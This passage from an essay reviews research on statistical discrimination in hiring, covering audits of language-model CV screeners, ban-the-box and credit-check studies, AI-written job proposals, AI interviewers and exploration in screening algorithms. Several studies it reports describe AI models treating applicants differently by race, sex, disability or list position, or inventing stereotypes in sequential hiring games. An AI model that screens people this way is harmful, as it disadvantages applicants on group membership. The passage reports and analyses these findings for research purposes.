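Audits also differ in how they signal an applicant's group. Wang and colleagues stated sex, race and disability outright, which is unambiguous but may trigger a model's training on discrimination. A name is more realistic, but it also suggests social class. In *AgentFairBench*, the names' perceived class tracked their perceived race, so the experiment could not separate the two. Ul Haq and colleagues tried both methods on JEV, a small model built to make decisions without generating text. Stating that a candidate was Asian made no significant difference to the score, while an Asian name lowered it by 0.11 points out of 100. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found less bias by gender and race in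 recent models but significant bias by educational background. Bone and colleagues studied graduation year, which indicates an applicant's age.

Making a model choose between candidates can turn a negligible preference into a large gap in selection. If a model would score two people 80.1 and 80.0, it will pick the first every time it is forced to choose. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models on CVs they had written to hint at one of five ethnic backgrounds. In one comparison where the models had to pick a winner, they appeared to select minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo ones. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and separate scores for minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

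A model that cannot declare a tie may choose on an arbitrary basis, such as which CV came first. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose women over men 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by randomising the order and pairing candidates with different qualifications, but their forced choices probably still show larger group effects than separate scores would. Hoffmann and colleagues found that gender and ethnicity mattered more when their model ranked candidates side by side than when it scored them one at a time. Ranking thousands of applicants for a few interviews is closer to a forced choice, so results from separate scoring may understate group effects in practice.

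Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. There was then a gap in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates, far larger than most audits with simpler prompts have found.

### What an audit by name can show

These experiments show that a name or a stated trait changed a model's output, but not how a screener treats real groups of applicants, whose CVs differ in many other ways. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes names and pronouns before rating applicants. It would pass an audit that changes only names, yet it could still infer race or sex from the rest of the file and penalise people for it. When they removed details such as names and pronouns from the real teaching applications, selection rates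 for each group hardly changed, and models could still infer applicants' race and sex.

An average gap of zero can also hide many changed decisions. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two halves of a pair in 2,803 of 24,024 cases (about 12%), though some of those differences may be ordinary inconsistency. It favoured the white name 1,382 times and the Black name 1,421 times, so it had no racial preference on average. A model can also encode differences between groups without those differences affecting its average decisions. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant gap in hiring rates between demographic groups, but concluded that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions that models encode internally.

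No audit described here observes how anybody performs at work, which is the greatest limitation for studying statistical discrimination. As with correspondence experiments on human employers, researchers can't identify the cause of a gap from the gap alone. To find it, they would need applications from people whose later performance is known, and would have to check whether a model's adjustment for group made its predictions more or less accurate.

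*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise better qualifications on paper. The researchers constructed pairs of CVs in which one had every relevant qualification of the other and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96% of the time. When candidates were equally qualified, the models did not reliably decline to choose, and in some occupations, including software engineering, some of them favoured Black and female candidates. Recognising better qualifications is necessary for predicting job performance, but it doesn't show that a model can predict it.

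### What remains of the default

Many language models take group membership into account by default, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that they do so because it makes their predictions about workers more accurate. Their developers never trained them for that accuracy. The effects also change direction with the task. In hiring decisions, they mostly favour women and Black candidates but penalise disabled candidates. Post-training is the most likely reason these preferences noticeably affect choices.

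Statistical discrimination may still explain part of what these models do. The relative penalties for missing information and the lower salary estimates for women suggest this, although both have other possible explanations. Most of these audits also presented each application or pair separately, so they would miss any bias that a model formed during a longer task.

Premise 2 also holds again if an employer trains a language model further on its own hiring or performance records, or feeds a language model's scores into a conventional model that learns from those records. The argument about in-house models then applies in both cases.

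## What happens when employers can see more or less about applicants

Phelps's formula predicts that group averages matter more to employers who know less about each applicant. Economists can test this in real labour markets because US laws and company policies have changed what employers know many times since the 1980s, for instance by hiding criminal records or introducing job tests. Most of the evidence concerns human recruiters, but a model trained for accuracy and given group membership should respond to such changes in the same direction.

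### Hiding criminal records

Many American job applications used to ask people to tick a box if they had a criminal record. "Ban the box" laws forbid employers to ask at that stage. 24 states had adopted such policies by the time the first studies of their side effects appeared, according to the Collateral Consequences Resource Center's *Do ban-the-box policies increase racial discrimination in hiring?* Supporters hoped to help black men in particular, who have records more often than white men. But employers who want to avoid people with records may guess from an applicant's race when they can no longer ask.

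Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested this with about 15,000 online applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City, sent before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. The applicants were fictitious young men with distinctly black or distinctly white names, some with a felony conviction and some without. Employers who asked about records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant who had none. White applicants to these employers got 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban, and 43% more after the employers removed the box. The 7% gap is close to the gap of about 9% that Kline, Rose and Walters measured at Fortune 500 companies.

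Accurate guesses about records can't easily explain such a large increase. When employers could see a conviction, it cut the chance of a callback by about 39%. Suppose that employers who can't see records reduce each applicant's chance in proportion to how likely a conviction seems. To widen the gap from 7% to 43%, they would have to act as though at least 65% of the black applicants had felony convictions, even if they assumed that none of the white applicants did. The calculation is rough, because a slightly higher perceived risk can decide a close case. But it fits Agan and Starr's interpretation that employers exaggerate the real difference in conviction rates. If so, the ban led to inaccurate statistical discrimination.

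The experiment's main weakness is that it measured callbacks rather than hires. In a companion paper, Agan and Starr (2017) point out that most applicants are filtered out at the callback stage, but an employer who calls back fewer black applicants could still hire the same number.

Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen (2020) studied actual employment in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*. Because places adopted the laws at different times, they could compare changes in employment across places, using the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. The laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. This effect is surprisingly large given that many of the laws covered only public employers.

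Later work has weakened this result. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Anne Burton and David Wasser corrected errors in how the laws were coded. They still found a similar effect in the Current Population Survey, but no significant effect in the American Community Survey, which has a much larger sample and should have detected one. The Washington Examiner's *Study: 'Ban the Box' Can Increase Racial Discrimination* describes another early analysis, a draft in which the economists Shoag and Veuger concluded instead that the laws helped low-skilled black workers and probably harmed women, who are less likely to have convictions.

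In *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, Evan Rose (2021) studied people with records directly, using administrative data on convictions and earnings. Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law had negligible effects on their employment, possibly because it only delayed when employers could ask about records. An employer who runs a background check before making an offer can still reject the same people, and has less need to guess from race in the meantime. Because the study concerns people with convictions, it can't rule out that employers treated black applicants without convictions worse.

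The callback experiment is good evidence that hiding records made employers rely more on race when they first sorted applications. Whether many black men missed out on jobs as a result is much less clear. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Agan and Starr concluded that the policy alone is counterproductive for reducing racial disparities. They suggested pairing it with better enforcement of discrimination law, or with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records.

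### Hiding credit reports

Some American employers check applicants' credit reports, and several states have banned the practice. In *Deleting a Signal*, Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson compare unemployed people's chances of finding work before and after the bans. They found that the bans reduced black jobseekers' job-finding rate by about 3 percentage points, even though black Americans have lower credit scores on average. Black workers hired under a ban were also about 3 points more likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers had become worse at choosing among black applicants.

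Bartik and Nelson's explanation relies on Aigner and Cain's idea of unequal noise. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise in employers' other screening tools, such as interviews, is around 60% higher for black applicants than for white applicants. When employers can't see credit reports, they therefore lose a larger share of their information about black applicants.

Suppose that black and white applicants are equally productive on average, and that productivity has a variance of 100 in each group. The noise in an interview has a variance of 100 for white applicants and 256 for black applicants, so its standard deviation is 60% higher for black applicants. A credit report adds a second signal with a noise variance of 100 for everyone, unrelated to the noise in the interview. With both signals, reliability is 0.67 for white applicants and 0.58 for black applicants. Without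 the credit report, it is 0.50 for white applicants and 0.28 for black applicants. If the employer hires anyone whose predicted productivity is at least 10 points above average, banning credit reports reduces the share of white applicants it hires from 11% to 8%, and the share of black applicants from 9% to 3%.

In this example the employer knows that the groups are equally productive, and the ban still hurts one of them more. However, the estimate of how noisy interviews are comes from Bartik and Nelson's model rather than direct observation. States also chose whether to ban credit checks, so another difference between them might explain part of the result.

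### Letting applicants prove a stereotype wrong

Drug tests, unlike these bans, give employers more information about applicants. An employer who believes that drug use is more common among black applicants, and can't check, may be less willing to hire any of them. Testing lets the majority who don't use drugs prove that they don't.

Abigail Wozniak (2015), in *Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment*, compared states that passed laws encouraging or restricting drug tests at work. Laws that encouraged testing raised black employment by 7% to 30% in industries where testing is common, and raised black workers' relative wages there by 1.4% to 13%. The gains were largest for low-skilled black men. Employers that did not test seemed to hire white women instead. The ranges are wide because the estimates depend on which states and workers Wozniak compared. Some of the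 increase in employment may come from people moving from other industries.

Criminal background checks follow the same pattern. In *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (2006), Harry Holzer, Steven Raphael and Michael Stoll used an early-1990s survey of more than 3,000 employers in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles. Employers who ran checks were more likely to have hired a black worker, especially a black man. This is only a correlation, since employers chose whether to run checks. But the link was stronger among employers who said they were unwilling to hire people with records. We would expect this if such employers use race to guess who has a record when they don't run checks. It is harder to explain if employers who run checks are simply less prejudiced.

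### Why a test need not reduce minority hiring

Unlike drug tests, which most people pass, job tests often produce lower average scores for minority applicants, which could reduce minority hiring. In *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, David Autor and David Scarborough (2008) used records from a national retailer whose 1,363 stores switched from informal hiring to a computerised test over about a year. Minority applicants scored lower, but the test had no measurable effect on the minority share of hires. Both minority and other hires stayed in their jobs longer, by 10% or more overall.

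A test changes a group's share of hires only by adding to the employer's previous judgement. The earlier groups A and B have mean productivities of 60 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10. They are equally large, and the employer hires the best fifth of all applicants. The table shows group B's share of hires. In one column the employer uses Phelps's formula to combine each score with the group average, and in the other it ignores the group and hires everyone above a single pass mark.

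| Reliability of the test | Group B's share, using group averages | Group B's share, single pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 21% |
| 1 | 18% | 18% |

An employer who had been relying on group averages hires more people from group B when the test improves, even though group B scores 10 points lower on average on each of these tests. With a poor test, almost nobody from group B can score high enough to outweigh the group's average. An employer with a single pass mark hires fewer people from group B as the test improves, because the results depend less on luck, which favoured neither group. The two columns show the same figures when the test is perfect.

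Autor and Scarborough argue that they got this result because the managers' informal judgements already reflected the average difference between the groups accurately. The test then helped managers pick better workers within each group but gave them no new information about the groups themselves. It would have lowered minority hiring if managers had been unaware of a real difference, and raised minority hiring if they had exaggerated one. The study covers low-paid retail jobs at one firm and measures productivity mostly by how long workers stayed.

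The table also shows that easily available information about individual applicants doesn't always help the lower-scoring group. It helps when it replaces statistical discrimination, in which employers guess from the group's average, but it can leave the group with fewer jobs when it replaces a noisy procedure that ignores group membership.

### When anyone can write a good application

AI has made carefully tailored applications a less reliable sign of an applicant's ability and interest. They used to suggest both, partly because they took effort to write. The economist Michael Spence introduced this idea, called costly signalling, in 1973. In his account, a signal is informative if good workers can send it more easily than bad workers can. Once a language model can write a tailored application in seconds, producing one takes everyone about the same effort.

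Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied how this affected Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade each proposal from 0 to 18 on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had understood the task, with double weight on the five that concerned tailoring to the job. They measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

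Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores for it, and a score one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers were right to favor better proposals, because the hired workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023 the website introduced its own AI writing tool. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. By 2024 a better proposal no longer predicted a five-star rating, although the time a worker spent still did. Employers adjusted fairly quickly. Scoring three points higher had raised a worker's chance of being hired by 30% to 40%, but after the tool arrived the increase was only about 10%. Proposals varied more than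 before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences.

### A market without written signals

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of losing the signal, because AI also changed which jobs employers posted and how productive freelancers were. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a structural model (a set of equations for how workers and employers make decisions) and estimated it on data from before ChatGPT.

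In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost, which is the lowest payment they would accept for the job. They choose a price and how much effort to put into the proposal. The cost of effort is

effort² ÷ (2 × e^ability)

so the same proposal costs an able worker less. The proposal's quality depends on effort plus noise. Employers see the proposal, the price and some facts about the worker, but not ability or effort. They value each applicant at:

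value of visible characteristics + *β* × expected ability − *α* × price + random taste

Expected ability is the average ability of workers with the same characteristics who send proposals of that quality. In equilibrium, employers' beliefs about that average are correct, and workers choose the best price and effort for themselves given those beliefs.

The researchers could then estimate workers' ability from their behaviour. If a worker spends ten minutes on a proposal when the extra time hardly improves their chances, the effort must be easy for them, so the model assigns them high ability. This estimate is based on writing effort and doesn't directly measure coding skill, but it did predict five-star ratings among hired workers, even after the researchers accounted for reputation, price and country.

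The quality of a worker's proposal was fairly informative about the worker's ability, with a correlation of 0.55 between the two. Galdin and Silbert also sorted workers into 56 groups by visible characteristics, namely region, reputation on the website and how soon they responded to a job post. Differences between these groups explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

They then simulated a market in which writing takes no effort, proposals carry no information, and employers judge each worker's ability by the average of the worker's group. This is Phelps's formula with a reliability of zero. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The hiring rate fell most, by 24%, for able workers with high costs, who had relied on good proposals to justify their prices and could not compete on price alone. It rose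 most, by 39%, for workers with low ability and high costs, though from a low starting point. Average wages fell by about 5%, and workers as a whole were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers were slightly better off because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires.

The simulation goes further than the real market did, because employers in 2024 still gave some weight to proposals. They valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in a proposal as much as a $15 price cut, down from $26.

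### Whether AI-written applications increase discrimination

Galdin and Silbert did not measure effects by race or sex, and their data did not include the names and profile pictures that employers on the website could see. The claim that AI-written applications make employers rely more on race or sex is therefore an inference from Phelps's formula, and no study here shows it happening to real applicants.

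The researchers describe the changes in hiring for the groups they did measure as "far more muted" than those by ability. That is because a standard deviation of ability was worth about $52 to employers, and the 3% figure implies that the group averages had a standard deviation of only about $9. Even an employer who relied entirely on those averages would treat most groups much alike.

The estimates by region also show how hard it is to predict who would lose. At the same ability and price, employers valued workers from South Asia about $75 less than workers from Europe. The model can't be used to determine whether this reflects distaste or some kind of skill that proposals don't reveal. Yet South Asian workers had higher average estimated ability in all twelve combinations of reputation and response time for which the paper compares the two regions. If employers used only accurate averages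 of this ability, relying on them more would help South Asian workers slightly. If employers held false beliefs about South Asia, relying on those beliefs more could hurt these workers.

Employers who stop trusting applications may also turn to other information. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) is a study of cover letters on the same website. It found that AI helped weaker writers most, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Cui, Dias and Ye expect employers to shift towards evidence that is harder to fake, and warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Workers from a group that has had fewer chances to build a record would then be at a disadvantage against equally able workers from other groups. This would be systemic rather than statistical discrimination.

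Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright argue in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2024) that AI can make employers' judgments of applicants more or less accurate, depending on who gains most from it. If AI improves experts' applications more than novices', employers can tell the two groups apart more easily. On Freelancer.com, however, weaker writers gained more than stronger ones.

Employers may also rationally give up screening that takes effort. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) gives an example in which such screening selects exactly the same applicants as an effortless ranking based only on their observable traits, so dropping it simply saves effort. If those traits include sex or race, or proxies for them, the ranking would be statistical discrimination.

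### The same interviews, scored by AI and by people

In the studies discussed so far, people made the hiring decisions. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared human recruiters with a commercial AI screener on the same interviews. They advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and invited most applicants to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer. Four professional recruiters and the AI screener then scored about 1,000 completed interviews using the same criteria. The screener read only transcripts, and its vendor had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

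The table shows the gaps, measured in standard deviations, and the make-up of the top quarter under each kind of scoring. "Underrepresented minorities" are mainly black and Hispanic applicants. Of the people interviewed, 59% were men and 32% were underrepresented minorities.

| | AI tool | Recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Women's average score minus men's | +0.25 | −0.11 |
| Underrepresented minorities' average minus others' | +0.19 | −0.14 |
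| Men's share of the top quarter | 48% | 63% |
| Underrepresented minorities' share of the top quarter | 37% | 30% |

The recruiters' gap between men and women could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the other gaps in average scores are statistically significant. The paper also reports larger differences for the top tenth, but these are less reliable because recruiters gave so many people the same scores that their top tenth and top quarter had the same cutoff.

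To see whose scores were more accurate, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. Applicants the AI tool had scored one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role. For the recruiters' scores, the difference was 3.9 points, and it shrank to 0.9 once the researchers took the AI score into account. This is partly because recruiters seem to have made up their minds early. Their scores for later answers closely followed their score for the first one and added almost nothing to their predictions, while the AI tool's predictions improved with each answer.

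This suggests that the AI tool extracted more information about individuals from the same interviews, so it should have relied less on group averages. But the experiment doesn't establish that this is why the gaps reversed. The tool had only text, while the recruiters could hear each applicant and often see them, so the tool also had less direct information about sex and race. Women may also have given answers that the tool happened to score highly. To separate these explanations, the researchers could have had recruiters score the transcripts too.

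Finding a new job or role is also an imperfect measure of merit. AI scores alone explained only 2% of the variation in who found one, and the outcome depends on other employers, who may themselves discriminate. Avery and colleagues found that the scores predicted success about equally well for each sex and ethnic group. That doesn't show whether women and men with the *same* score did equally well, which one would need to know to say that either the tool or the recruiters had marked a group down unfairly.

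The interview format partly offset the tool's effect on women. Of the applicants invited to an asynchronous interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. In a control group, 85% confirmed they were still interested. Men were 5.1 percentage points more likely than women to complete the asynchronous interview, but there was no similar difference by race. An employer that adopts both the format and the AI scoring may therefore shortlist more women even though fewer women remain in the pool.

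### Choosing an AI interviewer as a signal

AI can also conduct the interview. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran an experiment with a recruitment company that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the interview and a standardised test of language and analytical skills.

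Applicants interviewed by AI received job offers 9.7% of the time, compared with 8.7% for those interviewed by people, and were more likely to still be in the job a month after starting. The AI interviews covered 6.8 topics on average, and the human interviews covered 5.5. But recruiters gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when AI had done the interviewing.

The clearest evidence on groups comes from a survey of applicants, in which 3.3% of those interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by people. Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and it measured whether they felt discriminated against, not whether men and women had equal chances of being hired.

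Among the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who picked a person. A firm can therefore learn something about an applicant from this choice before the interview starts. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi, based on the same experiment, of how using that information affects hiring. In that model, when firms ignore the choice, applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better, and firms hire more people, including more poor matches. When firms consider the choice without applicants knowing, firms hire more accurately, high-ability applicants gain and low-ability applicants lose. Once applicants know and choose strategically, firms and high-ability applicants still gain slightly, and low-ability applicants remain worse off than if the firm had assigned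 interviewers at random.

A firm that marks down applicants for choosing an AI interviewer judges them partly by the average of everyone who made that choice, so a strong applicant who prefers the AI is rated lower because weaker applicants chose it too. The calculation is the same as in statistical discrimination, but people who choose an AI interviewer are not a demographic group, and the losers in the model are low-ability applicants of any background. The choice could still act as a proxy for gender, for example. If women chose the AI more often than men because they expected fairer treatment from it, the firm would mark down women more often than men.

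## Screeners that learn only from the people they hire

Employers revise their judgments of individual workers as they see them work, and the same experience might be expected to correct false beliefs about a group. In *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (2001), Joseph Altonji and Charles Pierret used a long-running survey of young Americans that included scores from an aptitude test, which employers generally didn't see. If employers judge new workers by easily seen facts such as education and later by their actual work, then as workers gain experience, education should affect their wages less and the test score should affect them more. Young men's wages followed this pattern. Altonji and Pierret found little evidence that employers had used race in the same way as education to set wages.

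But employers can learn this way only about people who have jobs. If a screener rejects an applicant because of a false belief, the applicant never gets the chance to disprove it.

### Missing outcomes

A screener trained on job performance has labels only for people the firm hired, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. More records don't solve it, because every new record also comes from someone the firm hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a large American company where recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their CVs and about 90% of interviews led to no hire. Of 88,666 applications, around 500 led to someone taking a job.

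Li and colleagues describe three ways to train a model on such records, two of which treat a rejection as proof that the applicant was weak. One predicts recruiters' decisions, which exist for every applicant. The other predicts who gets hired and counts everyone who never had an interview as a failure. Pymetrics' method has a similar weakness. Its positive examples are people who already work for the client, so they include no one from a group the client has never hired.

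The third option is to train only on applicants whose outcomes are known. This assumes that rejected applicants resemble accepted ones with the same recorded features. Suppose 50 theatre graduates apply and recruiters interview the five who seem most impressive, for reasons the data don't capture. A model trained on those five will overestimate the other 45. Selective labels can therefore make a model too optimistic about a group as well as too pessimistic. Unlike an underestimate, an overestimate will lead a firm that acts on it to hire more of the group and discover the mistake.

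### Two unlucky hires

Suppose that 60% of hires succeed in both group A and group B. The screener doesn't know this and starts from a uniform prior, which means that it treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Its estimate for each group is then:

estimated success rate = (successes + 1) ÷ (hires + 2)

This gives an estimate of 50% before any hires. The firm first hires two people from each group, then always hires from the group with the higher estimate.

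The probability that both hires from group B fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they do, the estimate for group B falls to 1 ÷ 4, or 25%. If at least one of the two hires from group A succeeded, the estimate for group A is 50% or 75%, so the firm hires from group A next. As it keeps hiring from group A, that estimate moves towards 60%. The estimate for group B stays at 25% because the firm collects no more evidence about it. The firm will return to group B only if the estimate for group A drops below 25%, and the chance of that ever happening is less than 1%.

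Good luck has no such lasting effect. If both hires from group B succeed, the estimate rises to 75%, which is too high. But the firm then keeps hiring from group B until the estimate comes down.

Either group can have the bad luck, so across many firms about as many would shut out group A as group B. One group ends up at a disadvantage everywhere only if firms start out knowing more about the other. Suppose the firm has long experience with group A and correctly estimates that group's success rate at 60%, but its starting estimate for group B is only 50%. It then never hires anyone from group B, even though it has had no bad experience with that group.

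A screener can avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. For example, it could score each group by its estimate plus three times the estimate's standard deviation, a measure of its uncertainty. After two failures, group B's standard deviation is 19 percentage points and its score is 83%. Group A's score starts out higher but falls as the firm learns more about the group, dropping below 83% after about 35 hires from group A. The firm then tries group B again. If that person succeeds, the estimate for group B rises to 40%, and the firm has reason to try another.

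With a bonus of two standard deviations instead of three, the firm would hire almost 700 people from group A before returning to group B. Even with three, four failures in a row would shut out group B for good. Many versions of the rule therefore let the bonus grow slowly over time, so that every option is eventually tried again.

If the low estimate is right, exploring leads the firm to hire people who do worse. In this example, both groups succeed equally often, so exploring neither hurts nor helps the firm, and only the members of group B lose when the firm avoids them. If their true success rate were 80%, avoiding them would also lose the firm 20 successes in every 100 hires.

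### Employers who give up on a group

An employer who understands the value of exploring may still stop too soon. *Endogenous Learning and the Persistence of Employer Biases in the Labor Market* (Lepage, 2020) models employers who know the average productivity of group A but are unsure about group B. The two groups are equally productive, and the employers' first guess about group B is correct on average. Each employer hires one worker at a time, sees how productive that person is and updates the guess.

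Suppose the first guess is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, and individual productivity has a standard deviation of 10. The guess counts for as much as four hires. If the first worker from group B has a productivity of 30, the new estimate for the group is (4 × 50 + 30) ÷ 5 = 46. The employer expects to lose 4 points by hiring from group B rather than group A at the same wage. It may still hire from group B because another hire would provide more information. But after enough bad experiences, the information is no longer worth the expected loss, so the employer stops hiring from group B and never learns that its estimate was too low.

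Lepage shows that, in the long run, the employers who still hire from group B know its true average and all the others underestimate it. The proportion who underestimate it equals group A's share of the workforce, so if 80% of workers belong to group A, 80% of employers underestimate group B. This result depends on the model's simplifications, especially the assumption that every employer hires one worker at a time.

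Flexible wages don't necessarily help group B. The group's wage has to fall until enough employers are willing to hire all its members, and that wage can stay below their productivity permanently. As in Becker's theory, it depends on the least biased employers needed to employ the whole group. The market would look prejudiced to an outsider, although nobody in it dislikes either group. The workers' behaviour doesn't cause the low wage either, since their productivity is fixed.

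Lepage also reports that a laboratory experiment supported the model's main predictions. But employers in the model know nothing about individual applicants and learn only from their own hires. A screener with good data on individuals relies less on a group average. A vendor that pools records from many clients is also less likely to be misled by a few unlucky hires, if some of those clients hire from the group.

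### A CV screener that explores

Li and colleagues tested whether exploration would change who gets an interview at a real firm. Their data cover applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. They trained two models on applicants whom the firm had interviewed in 2016 and 2017, labeled by whether each had received and accepted a job offer. They then had each model select as many people from the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019 as the recruiters had.

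The *supervised* model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The *exploring* model starts from the same predictions but adds a bonus:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × unusualness of the applicant's features

The bonus is larger for applicants who differ from those already in the training data, because the model would learn more from their outcomes. It depends on every recorded feature, including education, work history, race and sex, so a white applicant with a rare background can also receive a large bonus.

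| | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13% | 34% | – |
| Chosen by recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Chosen by the supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Chosen by the exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The supervised model is a screener trained for accuracy with race among its inputs, as in premise 2. It chose less than half as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the recruiters did. The exploring model chose more than twice as many as the recruiters did, and its estimated accuracy was only slightly lower than the supervised model's.

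The figures in the last column are uncertain because the researchers also had a selective-labels problem. They couldn't see how applicants rejected by the recruiters but chosen by a model would have done. They estimated this from interviewed applicants with similar recorded features, so the figures of 27% and 32% are wrong if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. However, recruiters saw little beyond the recorded features and never met the applicants.

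Li and colleagues also checked the result among applicants who had been interviewed. They compared the half that each model ranked highest with the half that recruiters would have been most likely to pick. Some 17% of the applicants who were only in the exploring model's half were hired, compared with 6% of those who were only in the recruiters' half.

The other check used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters were not detecting hidden quality. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, 8.5% of those with high exploring scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores, but this difference could be due to chance.

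The label is another weakness because it records whether the firm wanted to hire someone, so it may include interviewers' prejudices. The researchers had performance ratings or promotion records for only a couple of hundred hires, too few to show whether the people the models chose would have done better work.

### Whether exploration corrected any beliefs

Li and colleagues saw no sign that either model learned from the real data during the 16 months. They could update a model only with applicants whom both the model and the recruiters had chosen. The two models began with identical predictions, so the exploring model probably chose more Black and Hispanic applicants mainly because of the bonus, not because it had learned that the supervised model underrated them.

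They therefore ran a simulation in which the quality of Black applicants rose steadily during 2018, until the firm would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model adjusted quickly and by the end selected almost only Black applicants. The supervised model's estimate of Black applicants rose too, but much more slowly, because it selected so few of them to begin with. Its low estimate wasn't permanent, unlike the one for group B in the example of the two unlucky hires, because a CV screener selects people on many features at once and will usually accept a few members of a group that it underrates. When the researchers instead simulated a decline in minority applicants' quality, the exploring model selected far fewer of them.

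The bonus differs from a quota in this respect. The researchers also tried a supervised model that had to choose each group in proportion to its share of applicants, and only about 10% of its choices would have been hired. They attribute this to applying the quota to every batch of 100 applications, which forced the model to take minority applicants even when a batch had few good ones and to pass over good ones when a batch had many.

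The exploring model still increased diversity when race, ethnicity and sex were removed from its inputs. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 14% of those it chose, less than before but still more than the recruiters chose. The share of Asian applicants rose from 43% to 63%. They were the largest group, so the version that included race had treated being Asian as common and given them smaller exploration bonuses. Without that input, their education and work histories looked more unusual. The accuracy of the model's choices fell only slightly.

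Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using an exploring algorithm to hire. As far as they could tell, most commercial tools are supervised models. So by default, a screener does not test whether it is wrong about the people it rejects.

### Language models that form stereotypes from experience

The audits of language models described earlier mostly gave a model one application or one pair at a time. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead had models play a game in which they made a series of hires and saw the results. The game comes from psychology, where Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argued in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form false stereotypes by exploring in ways that seem sensible at the time.

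The player advises the mayor of an invented city. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and four applicants, one from each of four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player knows only which group each applicant belongs to. After choosing one, the player learns whether the hire was a success and earns a point if it was. The jobs are of four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know that.

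Wu and colleagues measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different types of job. Their index is 0 if each group's jobs are spread evenly over the four types, 1 if they are split evenly between two, and 2 if each group does only one type. Random choices score slightly above 0 because chance leaves some imbalance.

| Player | Sorting index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
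| Qwen 2.5-72B, asked to reason first | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked to answer directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

*AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports results for 15 models in a hiring game. The groups that ended up in each type of job varied from one game to the next, so the models were mostly reacting to early results rather than to the sound of the names. Within each model family, newer and larger models sorted the groups into different jobs more strongly. Models that did better on a standard bias test, which asks separate questions, also tended to sort more in this game.

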